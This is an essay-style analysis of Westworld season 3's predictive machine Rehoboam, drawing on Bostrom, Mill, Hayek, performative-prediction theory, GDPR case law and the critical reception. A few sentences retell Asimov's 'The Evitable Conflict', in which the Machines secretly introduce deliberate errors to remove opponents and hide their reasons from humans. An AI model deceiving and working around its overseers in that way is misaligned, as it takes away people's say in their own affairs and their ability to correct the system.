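Ćirković preferred to study the urn itself. Researchers would map how technologies depend on one another, identify the dangerous branches early and steer away from them. He compared this to a mechanic, who doesn't need to monitor every part of a car because he knows which ones tend to fail. The comparison is optimistic, since mechanics learn this from broken cars and nobody has seen a black ball to learn from. Ćirković acknowledged that a complete map was far off, but a government could use even a partial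 one to decide where to look, without watching everyone.

Another possibility is to make attacks less harmful. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised a scenario in which one AI gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences barely change. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion of his post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter repeated the advice to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". In the example above, making each dangerous person 90% less likely to succeed would raise the chance of survival to 61%, the same as removing 90% of them, without anyone having to find them.

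Defence works better against some weapons than others. Clean air and early detection can slow a pandemic, but little can protect a city once a nuclear bomb goes off in it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) was therefore pessimistic about relying on defence alone, which would require an effective answer to every weapon of mass destruction. It did not rule out surveillance, and suggested that AI monitors whose memories are wiped might protect people's privacy. Such monitors would be almost the opposite of Rehoboam, which keeps permanent records of people's lives, including what an eight-year-old said in a diner.

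### Paternalism and harm to others

Barría-Rodríguez described Serac as a pure paternalist and placed him opposite John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a society may use force against a member only to prevent harm to others, and that the member's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant."

Serac's answer is that he detains outliers mainly to protect everyone else from them, rather than for their own good, and Mill allowed force in such cases. Serac could add that the dead have no freedom, so anyone who cares about liberty should first care about preventing extinction. Bostrom made a milder version of this point when he wrote that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

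Mill accepted that governments should prevent crimes as well as punish them, but he thought the power to prevent was much easier to abuse, because almost anything a free person does could make some crime easier. Banning the sale of poison, for example, would stop murders but also innocent uses, so he suggested that sellers record who bought it and why. Bostrom proposed similar checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers and the staff of certain laboratories, though he warned that such measures would cover only some of the possible black balls. These checks would at least apply to people who want dangerous materials, whereas Serac acts against people for being hard to predict.

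Mill also thought that others should normally warn someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge and let him decide, unless the danger is certain or there is no time to speak. Rehoboam has at least ten years to warn Caleb about his predicted suicide and never does.

Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, openly defended this kind of interference. In a 1986 remark quoted by Barría-Rodríguez, he said without remorse that the country would not have progressed if the government had not intervened in very personal matters, including who people's neighbours were and how they spat. Singaporeans could at least hear this defence and argue with it, but Serac's subjects can't object to a policy they have never heard of, and he has no way of knowing whether they would accept it.

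Mill also valued unusual people because he thought that new ideas came from a small minority who needed freedom to develop them. Jean-Mi, who kept his brother alive and did much to invent the machine, turned out to be an outlier. If someone had been removing outliers in the 2030s, Serac might never have had Rehoboam, which he used to remove them.

### Knowledge that no planner has

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning on different grounds. Much of the knowledge an economy uses consists of facts about particular times and places, such as a machine standing idle or a ship sailing half empty. Millions of people each know a little of it. Prices let them act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, most without needing to know why it is scarce.

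Rehoboam seems designed to answer Hayek. It receives news of events within hours and has access to people's private messages, so it could find the idle machine and the half-empty ship. A planner in 1945 had to wait for paper reports, and part of Hayek's case did depend on that delay.

More data does not solve the whole problem, though, because some of the relevant facts don't exist until people act. Neither Caleb nor anyone else knows how good he would be at a skilled job, because no employer has let him try one. Hayek later described competition as a procedure for discovering such facts. A planner who assigns every job in advance stops producing the evidence he would need to assign jobs well. Rehoboam could vary its assignments to find out, but each experiment would slightly reduce the predictability that Serac wants.

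Hayek's argument is weaker against policing. People can learn from prices how scarce tin is, but not that someone is building a bomb, and plotters have good reason to hide what they know. Detecting them may well require a central agency to combine reports from many places. So Hayek gives a government good reason not to manage careers and marriages, which is most of what Rehoboam does, but he doesn't rule out the surveillance Bostrom described.

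### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Free societies often correct their mistakes by trying something else. Voters remove a bad government, or one country copies a policy that has worked in another. Serac could reply that this method fails for extinction, the one case he cares about, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Bostrom's discussion of timing partly supports him. A dangerous discovery might spread within days, while a surveillance system takes years to build, so a society that waits for proof of the danger could start building too late.

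The reply works only for disasters that are both permanent and worldwide. A city with too few nurses can train more, and a couple who should not have married can divorce. Serac uses the possibility of an uncorrectable mistake to justify controlling millions of decisions that people could have corrected themselves. He also makes new mistakes harder to correct, because a single planner makes them everywhere at once. Bostrom listed this among the dangers of a world government, which might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

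Serac cannot test his theory without leaving some outliers free, which he won't risk because he believes that a few of them anywhere could end the world. He can credit the machine if humanity survives and say that he needed more control if disorder grows, so nothing he observes could give him a reason to stop.

Serac's forecast of extinction also justifies his own power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) made a similar complaint about real warnings that AI could cause human extinction, arguing that they mainly distract people from surveillance for profit and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. A warning that serves the person giving it can still be true, but someone else should check it. Serac owns the only machine that can make the forecast, and he never allows an independent check.

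### Asimov's kindly Machines

Isaac Asimov imagined a gentler planner in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*. The story is set in 2052, six years before the date usually given for the season. Four great computers called the Machines manage the world's economy, and war and hunger have ended. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, is worried because the Machines have begun to make small errors. A steel company has produced too much steel, and a canal is behind schedule. He suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, who oppose the Machines, are ignoring the Machines' instructions.

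The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that the Machines expect some people to disobey and adjust their advice accordingly. Their errors are deliberate, and each one removes an opponent of the Machines from an important post, where he could do damage, but leaves him able to earn a living. Asimov's robots can't harm a human being, and Calvin reasons that the Machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole. They don't explain themselves because the truth would hurt people's pride.

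In Serac's programme, too, a machine identifies the people who threaten its plan and limits what they can do, and almost nobody knows. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because its future had always depended on economic forces and the fortunes of war. Serac says much the same when he describes history before Rehoboam as the ravings of a lunatic.

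Asimov's Machines differ from Rehoboam mainly in that the reader can assume they are right and are designed to minimise the harm they do. The risk from the planner itself in the survival formula is then close to zero, which makes the planner very hard to argue against. Calvin finds the result wonderful, but Byerley calls it horrible even though nobody starves or goes to prison. He objects to being ruled without a say, and a better machine would not change that. Most of the objections to Serac, by contrast, concern errors and abuses that Asimov's Machines don't commit. Anyone who would accept the Machines but not Rehoboam is asking for a more trustworthy planner, and the season gives no sign of how people could recognise one.

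### A machine for counter-revolution

Barría-Rodríguez interpreted Rehoboam through conservative political thought and called it the culminating machine of the counter-revolution. He began with Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that civil war results when people each follow their own opinion of good and evil, and that they should obey a sovereign in return for protection. He drew on the eighteenth-century writer Edmund Burke for the idea that people who can't restrain their own appetites need restraint from outside. He also used Joseph de Maistre, who hated the French Revolution and pictured society as a fragile building that collapses when old bonds loosen.

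This explains Serac's temperament well. He does not promise a perfect world, and fear of disorder moves him far more than hope does. This also makes sense of the fact, awkward for Dolores, that about half of humanity had no bad news in their profiles. Barría-Rodríguez, who pointed this out, asked whether the people the system had failed were entitled to destroy it for everyone else. Someone with a good job and a long life ahead might reasonably have preferred to keep the system.

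The comparison with Hobbes is the closest, but it leaves out what the subjects know. Hobbes's sovereign rules because people have agreed to obey him, and he must make his laws known to them. Hobbes also accepted that a man may resist someone who comes to kill or imprison him, even if that person has legal authority. Nobody agreed to obey Serac, and people can't stay safe by following a rule they have never heard of. Barría-Rodríguez noticed the secrecy but treated it as a detail of how the system operates.

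Burke and de Maistre fit less well, because Serac's method resembles that of the revolutionaries they both opposed. Burke distrusted anyone who redesigned society from abstract principles, and preferred institutions that had developed over generations. Barría-Rodríguez himself wrote that the conservative tradition since Burke has rejected building a social order from above, and that Rehoboam partly fits what the philosopher Roger Scruton called the planning fallacy. De Maistre mocked constitutions written for mankind in general and thought that lasting order came from God. Serac decided that there was no God and built a replacement in less than two decades.

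Barría-Rodríguez also claimed that Rehoboam contains troublesome people without eliminating them. The sleepers in Sonora support this, but other scenes contradict it. According to The Spool's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Recap*, Serac's solution is to send violent, suicidal and mentally ill people into wars that will weed them out. "There is no future for us as long as we have them," he says. The system also has outliers kill one another, as Francis's death shows.

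Barría-Rodríguez compared this use of outliers against outliers to the American constitution, in which James Madison hoped rival interests would check one another. But Madison also wanted this method to restrain the government. He wrote in *The Federalist* that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. Serac sets his subjects against one another, but nobody can check him.

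## What happens when people read their forecasts and the machine is deleted

Serac's secrecy protected both his position and the accuracy of Rehoboam's forecasts, which predicted how people would behave if they never read them. In "Genre" (12 April 2020), Dolores has the host posing as Connells send everyone their own profile, and people start to behave in ways their profiles did not predict.

### The files arrive

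Releasing the files is partly Caleb's idea. Culturess' *Westworld season 3 episode 5 review* (2020) describes him as insistent that Dolores send everyone their files, and asks whether the drug "genre" is part of the reason. Liam has just injected him with it, and it makes the world look and sound like a series of films. Liam opposes the release and, according to Scifi Empire, warns that society will tear itself apart. Signal Horizon's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5, Genre, Recap and Review* reports Caleb's reply that he would rather live in a world of chaos than in one Liam controlled.

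Dolores is at war with Serac, and she uses the files as a weapon. As the false Connells tells Bernard, "The right information, at the right time, is deadlier than any weapon." The files turn Serac's subjects against the order he built.

On the subway, passengers read their phones and start to cry or fight. Collider's *Westworld season 3 episode 5 recap review explained* mentions promotions that will never come and relationships that won't last. According to Signal Horizon, the files also cover whether people are unreliable, depressed or good parents, and whether they have the trait for Alzheimer's disease.

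Whether reading a forecast changes the outcome depends on what it predicts. A trait for Alzheimer's is there whether or not the carrier knows about it. A man who learns that he will never get a promotion may stop working late, so the forecast stays true and his employer loses the extra hours. A couple who read that they will separate may do it that night, years early. One file forecasts that a young girl will cut her wrists in five to eight years. This forecast is the most likely to fail, because her family now has time to get help. 411Mania's review said the chaos at least gave her a chance, and praised the episode for not trying to settle whether Dolores had done right.

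Liam is an early casualty. He reads Caleb's friends Ash and Giggles their forecasts, which are bleak for them and their families. Outside, as people riot, he says "they've retreated to their base selves." The group takes him to the place where Rehoboam expects Caleb to kill himself, and according to The Spool, Ash shoots Liam there.

The riots are poor evidence for Serac's view that people are violent without a machine to restrain them, though Liam's remark supports it. The rioters have just learned that a company decided whether they could marry. They are reacting to that discovery, so we can't infer much from their anger about how they would have lived if nobody had controlled them.

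### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Economists were already arguing about published forecasts in the 1920s. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, replied that a correct public forecast was possible in principle. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

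They separated private predictions, which nobody affected by them hears, from public ones. Let f be the published forecast, as a number between 0 and 1, and let R(f) be the outcome once people have read it. A public forecast is correct if

$$R(f) = f$$

Such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast leads to a slightly different outcome. At f = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at f = 1 it can't be above it, so the two must be equal somewhere between 0 and 1, inclusive. Simon's version of the argument uses a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The diagonal marks every forecast that comes true, and any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch it.

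Suppose half of a city's badly paid workers would give up looking for better jobs this year if nobody published a forecast. Publishing one discourages more of them, so if Incite forecasts that a share f will give up, the share who do is 0.5 + 0.3f. A forecast of 50% is correct if Incite keeps it private, but if Incite publishes it, 65% give up. Incite can correct the forecast to 65% and publish again, and each round brings it closer to the solution of f = 0.5 + 0.3f, which is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. At that level, the published forecast matches the share who give up.

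Drivers may react the other way. If a forecast says that most of them will use a certain bridge, many choose another route, so when the forecast share is f, the actual share might be 1 − f. Changing the forecast to match each result would then make it alternate between f and 1 − f without settling, but a forecast of 50% would be right the first time.

| Published forecast | Discouraged workers: 0.5 + 0.3f | Contrary drivers: 1 − f |
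|---|---|---|
| First | 50% forecast, 65% outcome | 80% forecast, 20% outcome |
| Second | 65% forecast, 69.5% outcome | 20% forecast, 80% outcome |
| Third | 69.5% forecast, 70.9% outcome | 80% forecast, 20% outcome |
| Stable | 71.4% forecast and outcome | 50% forecast and outcome |

A stable forecast can still do harm. The 71% forecast would be accurate if Incite published it, but about 21 more workers in every hundred would give up than if Incite published nothing.

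The result extends to many forecasts at once. If everyone's reactions were continuous, some set of ten billion risk forecasts would stay true after everyone had read them. Dolores instead sends out the private forecasts, which describe a world in which nobody has read them. Rehoboam has no data on mass publication from which to calculate better ones.

### The man who does the opposite

The argument fails for a person who always defies a yes-or-no forecast. He stays in if the machine predicts that he will go out tonight, and goes out if it predicts that he will stay in. Because his response jumps from one extreme to the other, neither forecast can be right. Giving him a percentage chance of going out doesn't help if he goes out whenever it is below 50 and stays in otherwise, because his actual chance is then always 0 or 100 percent and never matches the forecast.

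The machine can still predict him perfectly if it keeps the prediction from him. Before showing him a forecast that he will stay in, it can privately record that he will go out, and it will be right every time. Defying a forecast is therefore weak evidence of free will. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) discusses the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's example of an automatic fire-control system. When the system calculates that a shot will miss, it corrects the aim and makes its own forecast false, although it "obeys only natural laws."

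A forecaster can be right about the defiant man on average by choosing its forecasts at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that public forecasts can match outcomes on average, across a chosen set of statistical tests, even when people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. For example, the machine could toss a coin each evening and announce either a 49% or a 51% chance that the man will go out. He goes out after hearing 49% and stays in after hearing 51%. Over many evenings he goes out half the time, and the average forecast is also 50%, so the forecasts pass a test too coarse to separate the two announcements. But they are useless, with an R² of about −0.04, which is slightly worse than always guessing the average. Perdomo showed more generally that forecasts can pass such tests yet explain none of the variation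 in outcomes.

Sudden reactions may be common outside such examples. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who think the 1954 result rarely applies because continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour. Their objection is strongest for a single profile, since a woman may ignore a 49% risk of divorce and leave her husband at 51%. Among a million people with different thresholds, one person's jump changes the total by only a millionth, so the total responds almost smoothly to the forecast. An election forecast can therefore be stable even if most individual profiles can't. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

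Knowing that a correct forecast exists is also of little use to a forecaster who cannot find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, pointed out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. He distinguished "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when a correct private one is impossible.

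Rioters are probably closer to trackers. Suppose each resident of Los Angeles will join a riot if they expect more than a tenth of the city to join, and will stay home otherwise. Then a forecast that nobody will riot comes true if people believe it, and so does a forecast that everyone will. Incite could in principle have calmed the city by broadcasting the first forecast, but by then people had good reason to distrust it.

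A trusted forecaster in that position would be choosing what happens, and it could not use accuracy to decide which forecast to publish. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considered AI systems with this kind of influence. It proposed scoring a prediction while holding the outcome fixed, so that a system gains nothing by steering people towards one stable forecast over another. The forecast it settled on would then depend on chance factors such as its starting point. That would be safer than a machine with a goal of its own, although chance could still lead to the riot.

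### Seeing one's own score in Europe

Dolores could have let people request their own files and challenge them, roughly as European law provides. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company is processing about them. If the company makes automated decisions, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. One example in the law's preamble, online recruitment without human intervention, is close to Caleb's situation.

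Article 22 exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and have a human step in. Incite might try to rely on consent, since a man who needs work will agree to almost any form an employer gives him.

Incite could also argue that it only calculates scores and that employers make the decisions. The EU's highest court considered a similar argument in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. By the same reasoning, Incite would probably be responsible for Caleb's rejections if employers mostly followed his profile's recommendations. The SCHUFA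 judgment left open how much explanation people could demand, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes how a mobile operator refused a woman, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The scoring company told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the decision. An expert then proposed that the company disclose the data it had used, its formula and the value it had given CK on each factor. The company would also have to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had applied the same rule to everyone.

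The Court of Justice ruled that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company did not have to hand over the algorithm itself. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

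With these rights, Caleb could have learned that his mother's illness counted against him and asked a person to reconsider. The subway passengers get a conclusion without reasons, and nobody is left at Incite to hear a complaint. Some of their files also contain information about other people, whose rights Article 15 protects when someone asks for a copy. But the European procedure is slow. CK's case, which concerned an inexpensive contract, had been in the courts for years by the time of the ruling. The procedure also depends on people suspecting that someone has scored them and on the company obeying the law, and Serac would have had profiles of the judges in CK's case.

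Telling people their scores also publishes the forecasts on a small scale. If borrowers learn which facts matter, they may change those facts without becoming more likely to repay, which makes the score less accurate. This gives scoring companies a fair argument against disclosure, but the argument is much weaker for a forecast of suicide, because everyone should want the subject to prove the forecast wrong.

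In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from Article 22's general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. The *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that a February 2026 draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. That draft was a negotiating text and did not change the law. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that the EU had separated the proposals on the AI Act because some of its deadlines were close, so the later delays to that Act don't show that Article 22 has changed.

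### Solomon's strategy and Caleb's order

In "Crisis Theory" (3 May 2020), Caleb goes to Incite with a drive containing Solomon's strategy, which Dolores has told him to insert into Rehoboam. Ash and Giggles get him through the crowds and the police, in scenes for which Nolan and Joy's team took inspiration from the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020. Maeve stops Caleb before he reaches the machine, and Serac shows him Rehoboam's projection that Solomon's plan will end humanity within decades. Caleb has been following the strategy without knowing where it leads, much as he once took jobs from Rico without knowing who the client was.

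Dolores had also planned Caleb's part long before he agreed to it. She sees his defence of the hosts at the army exercise as an example of free will, and she gave him a role because of that one act. An employer who reads his profile also judges him by his past, but has much more data and a worse opinion of him.

Two details suggest that Caleb makes the final choice himself, despite the evidence that the season replaces Serac's plan with one by Dolores and Solomon. The program hidden in Dolores's last memory gives him command of Rehoboam, though she could presumably have written it to delete the machine directly. Maeve then tells him that Dolores chose him to decide. When he orders Rehoboam to erase itself, he has heard Serac's warning, Dolores's mind is gone, and nobody is forcing him.

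Dolores probably expected Caleb's choice, but a choice can be predictable and still free. She relied on his character and left him both options, whereas Rehoboam made his life predictable by taking options away. The finale therefore makes a reasonable case that Caleb is free at that moment.

The finale makes a weak case that deleting Rehoboam frees humanity. Caleb decides for ten billion people, including the roughly half who had no bad news in their files, and Dolores chose him without asking any of them. He also treats the decision as all or nothing, though he could have ordered the machine to stop assigning jobs and marriages while it kept running the traffic, or handed it to investigators. Deleting it destroys evidence about who gave Serac's orders and where he put people, and prevents anyone from examining the forecast of extinction.

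Rehoboam's forecast of extinction needed examination because the machine had always kept its predictions secret, so it had little data on how hard people would try to prove them wrong. People warned of extinction would try very hard to prevent it, though they might fail.

Bernard's conclusion is bleaker than Dolores's hopes for Caleb. He tells Stubbs, the host who has been protecting him, that the coming collapse was always going to happen and that Serac and Rehoboam had only been delaying it. Serac also expects collapse without the machine, but Bernard thinks it would eventually have happened even with it. He could be right if Rehoboam suppressed conflicts without resolving them, just as putting out every small forest fire can leave more fuel for a large one, but he offers no evidence. Even if he is right, the timing matters, because people might have used another twenty years to prepare.

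### What the fourth season does with freedom

The fourth season (June to August 2022) begins seven years later. Caleb works in construction again, but he has a wife and a daughter, Frankie, despite the note in his profile advising against marriage. He later dies fighting the host with Charlotte Hale's body, earlier than when Rehoboam had predicted he would kill himself.

The freedom Caleb won for everyone else does not last long. Hale infects people with a parasite, spread by flies, that makes them obey sound signals. It works fully only on people infected as children, so she waits a generation. Twenty-three years after Caleb's death, she controls human beings from a tower in New York, and hosts use the city as guests once used the park. A writer named Christina, who looks like Dolores, composes storylines for what she thinks are game characters, and real people live them out. Hale does not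 need to forecast what people will do because she has put them in loops like those Delos wrote for its hosts. The few who resist the signal are called outliers, as in Rehoboam's time.

About thirty years after Caleb deletes the machine, Rehoboam's forecast of extinction nearly comes true. A host copy of William changes the tower's signal so that humans and hosts kill one another, and by the last episode only a few survivors remain, with no future as a species. This doesn't vindicate Serac, because Hale was a copy of Dolores and Rehoboam had no accurate file on her. Serac also helped make her an enemy. In the third season she had come to care about the real Hale's family, and they were killed by a car bomb that Serac's side evidently meant for her.

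In the series' last scenes, the choice is Dolores's again. She rebuilds the original park in the Sublime, a virtual world where many hosts had taken refuge, and prepares one final test of whether conscious beings can escape their patterns. HBO cancelled the series in November 2022, so the test never took place on screen.

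## How critics and scholars received the change

Of the 28 *Westworld* episodes released by the end of the third season, "Genre", "Passed Pawn" and "Crisis Theory" had the lowest shares of positive reviews. In these episodes, viewers learn Rehoboam's history, see what Serac does to outliers, and watch Caleb delete the machine. The season as a whole did better. The review website Rotten Tomatoes counted 73% of 223 reviews as positive, and Metacritic's average of 23 critics' scores was 64 out of 100.

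### Scores and audiences

The Rotten Tomatoes percentage shows how many critics liked something, but not how much. If every critic gave a series a mildly favourable six out of ten, it could score 100%. The site also publishes an average mark, which gives a different impression of "Genre":

| | Positive reviews | Average mark out of 10 | Number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole season | 73% | 7.05 | 223 |
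| "Genre" | 68% | 7.71 | 19 |
| "Crisis Theory" | 45% | 6.4 | 20 |

"Genre" has a smaller share of positive reviews than the season but a higher average mark, because critics were split between calling it one of the best episodes of the series and calling it the worst. It had only 19 reviews, so one more favourable review would have brought its share level with the season's. The finale did badly on both measures, and would have needed about six more favourable reviews out of 20 to match the season's share.

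The overall score also includes opinions that critics formed before they knew much about Rehoboam. HBO gave them the first four episodes in advance, so they had seen Caleb's profile but not the sleepers in Sonora or Caleb's choice. Before the premiere, Tim Surette of TV Guide wrote in *Westworld Season 3 Review* that the writers had got rid of the second season's mistakes, but his later review was titled *We Should Have Seen Westworld's Disappointing Finale Coming*.

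Viewership did not track the critics' scores. About 0.90 million Americans watched the first episode live, compared with 0.77 million for "Genre" and 0.89 million for the finale. Recordings added between 0.5 and 0.7 million viewers for each of the first seven episodes. People choose to watch an episode before they know whether it is good, so the recovery at the end doesn't mean that viewers liked the finale more than critics did.

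According to WBUR's *'Westworld' (Finally) Ties It All Together In Season Finale* (2016), no HBO series had ever drawn a larger audience in its first season than *Westworld*. Alison Herman, one of the critics quoted in Primetimer's *Westworld looks fresh with its hard reset*, put the audience at 12 million in 2016 and 10 million for the second season. By those figures, the series had lost about a sixth of its audience before Rehoboam appeared. The figures probably include repeats and streaming, so comparing them with 0.9 million live viewers would greatly exaggerate the later fall. Looking back on the third season, Collider judged that it "had little impact" compared with the early excitement.

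### A clearer story

Viewers had good reason to want a simpler series. The second season jumped between periods without warning, and CNN (2018) afterwards called *Westworld* "near-impenetrable". Events in the third season mostly happen in order, which Empire thought gave the story momentum and made up for leaving the park. GamesRadar+'s *Why Westworld is at its best* conceded that consequences now mattered less in the series, but still considered it a huge improvement on the "slog" of the second season.

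In her Time review, *Westworld Season 3 Is Hard Reset That Feels Like a Long Con*, Berman (2020) liked the faster pace but was still unsure after four episodes who was who or what was real. CNN's Brian Lowry made a similar complaint after the finale, when he found the show increasingly incomprehensible. The complaint is fair even though the season simplifies time, because Dolores's copies can look like anyone and death is often temporary. None of this confusion comes from Rehoboam, whose story is fairly easy to follow.

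Other critics could follow the new season but missed the difficulty of the earlier ones. Daniel D'Addario, also quoted by Primetimer, thought straightforward storytelling would satisfy fans but limit the show's power. Richard Lawson found the result flat and "occasionally hokey", and wished the writers had kept to their original approach instead of courting a wider audience. These critics objected to making *Westworld* a thriller. The writers could have made a slow, puzzling series about Rehoboam, which might have suited a machine whose subjects don't know what is happening to them.

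### A threat closer to viewers' lives

The best argument in the season's favour is that its danger is familiar, since many viewers have applied for a job and never learned why they didn't get it. Berman noted that Dolores and Caleb share a contempt for rich technocrats who can limit people's lives with data they own. Meghan O'Keefe, in the same collection of reviews, found Caleb refreshingly real beside the park's wealthy guests and described him as a man used to being ignored. Matt Zoller Seitz thought the fear that humanity was about to lose control kept the drama going even in weak scenes.

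Brandon Katz wrote that the series was answering "questions we were never really asking", such as whether free will is a myth and whether humanity needs a benevolent dictator. Unlike most complaints about the season, this one would apply however well the writers had handled Rehoboam. It is hard to reconcile with the objections of students in England that August, who were asking why a formula should decide their exam grades. But Katz was right about the way the series put the question. The characters in *Westworld* spend more time on free will than on appeals, while a student who loses a university place wants to know who made the decision and how to appeal, and doesn't need to settle whether free will exists.

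Critics also disagreed about the city where the season takes place. Berman praised its design, with plants growing over tall towers, and thought the new setting allowed the kind of world-building that had made people patient with the first season. Inverse's *Westworld Season 3 Review* admired the skyline too, but said computer-generated scenery made some settings look like scenes from an expensive video game. Its reviewer preferred the Old West and the new wartime park. Rolling Stone's reviewer also thought the real world lacked the park's vastness and depth.

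### Thin characters and long explanations

The A.V. Club's *Westworld offers a shallow hope for the future* argued that the characters were too thin for anyone to care what happened to them, however good the actors were. The season's 11 Emmy nominations fit that judgement fairly well. Thandie Newton and Jeffrey Wright were nominated for acting, and the other nine nominations were in creative and technical categories.

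The reviewer's main example was Caleb. The finale encourages viewers to suspect that he took part in raping hosts during the army exercise, until it reveals near the end that he stopped it. The reviewer objected that nobody had doubted Caleb's decency, and that the season would have been more interesting if they had. Such doubt would also have strengthened Serac's case. If Caleb had done something terrible, Rehoboam's low assessment of him might have been partly right, and viewers would have had to decide whether a dangerous man deserves a chance. Because Caleb is plainly decent, they can reject the assessment without considering that question.

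Dolores changes a great deal, and the season barely explains why. *Deus Ex* (2020), a long critique on the science fiction blog Wrong Questions, asked when she had started to care about humans. It suggested a better story in which Dolores wants to join humans against their common oppressors, Maeve wants to leave them alone, and the copy in Charlotte Hale's body wants to destroy them. All three positions exist in the season, but the characters rarely argue about them. This is a failure of execution, because Rehoboam gives each of them a reason to choose a side.

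Wrong Questions also complained that the season consists largely of characters explaining the plot to one another. A week earlier, The A.V. Club's reviewer had similarly compared "Passed Pawn" to reading an encyclopedia's summary of a season. The problem comes partly from the subject. In the first season, the writers could show Dolores's loop by repeating her morning, but a job rejection looks the same whether a machine or an ordinary employer is responsible, so someone has to tell Caleb about Rehoboam. The writers found another way in the subway scene in "Genre", where passengers learn about the machine from their phones and viewers can see the effect on their faces.

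The writing can be hard to judge, as one disputed line shows. The A.V. Club mocked Caleb for saying that the Russian civil war "was anything but civil." Commenters on the review replied that the cliché was deliberate, since Serac's staff had invented some of Caleb's war memories and might well have written them badly. This defence is clever, but it would excuse almost any bad line Caleb speaks about the war.

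### Gaps in Rehoboam's society

Wrong Questions separated the idea of Rehoboam from its execution more carefully than most reviews did. On paper, it said, the idea was "a brilliant expansion" of the show's premise, because most humans turn out to live much as hosts do. But it thought the writers had not worked out what such a society would be like.

One example is the doctor at the hospital where William, the former Delos executive, is a patient. When the profiles go out, hers describes her as likely to abuse prescription drugs and sleep with patients. The blog asked how someone with that profile had got into medical school, when Rehoboam keeps Caleb out of far less responsible jobs. Rehoboam revises its forecasts, so the doctor's may have worsened after she qualified, but a machine that manages everyone's work should then have moved her away from patients and drugs.

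Serac identifies the host posing as Charlotte Hale because she turns to her family in a crisis, which Rehoboam's analysis says the real Charlotte would never have done. He is right that she is a host, but his reason is false. A flashback shows the real Charlotte recording a message for her young son during the massacre at the end of the first season. No character ever points out the mistake, and Wrong Questions could not tell whether it was a plot hole or a sign that Rehoboam's analysis was worthless. If the writers meant it as an error by the machine, it is one of the best in the season, because reaching the correct conclusion gives Serac no reason to doubt the profile that misled him.

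The blog also asked why a world run for humanity's safety still has wars, inequality and poor access to healthcare. It suggested that an unequal society may be easier to control, and that war may give poor, violent young men somewhere to go. Serac's remarks about sending troublesome people to fight partly support the explanation about war. The season explains less about inequality. Solomon claims that hunger and crime fell, but viewers spend most of their time with Caleb and his friends and see little of this improvement.

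The hardest question, which the season never considers, is whether Rehoboam is less fair than a society in which success depends on a person's parents or skin colour. A forecast might help a talented child from a poor family whom employers would otherwise ignore. Caleb's profile suggests that the machine is no great improvement, because it counts his mother's schizophrenia against him and so penalises him for his family's misfortune in a new way. Still, one profile can't show how Rehoboam treats poor people in general. The writers could have included someone whom the machine had helped overcome a bad start, and who had something to lose when Caleb deleted it.

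The riots are another missed chance. Wrong Questions noted that Dolores, Serac's enemy, had secretly funded and directed some of the violence to cover her attack on Incite. That makes the disorder even weaker evidence for Serac's view of human nature.

### The ending and the lost questions about hosts

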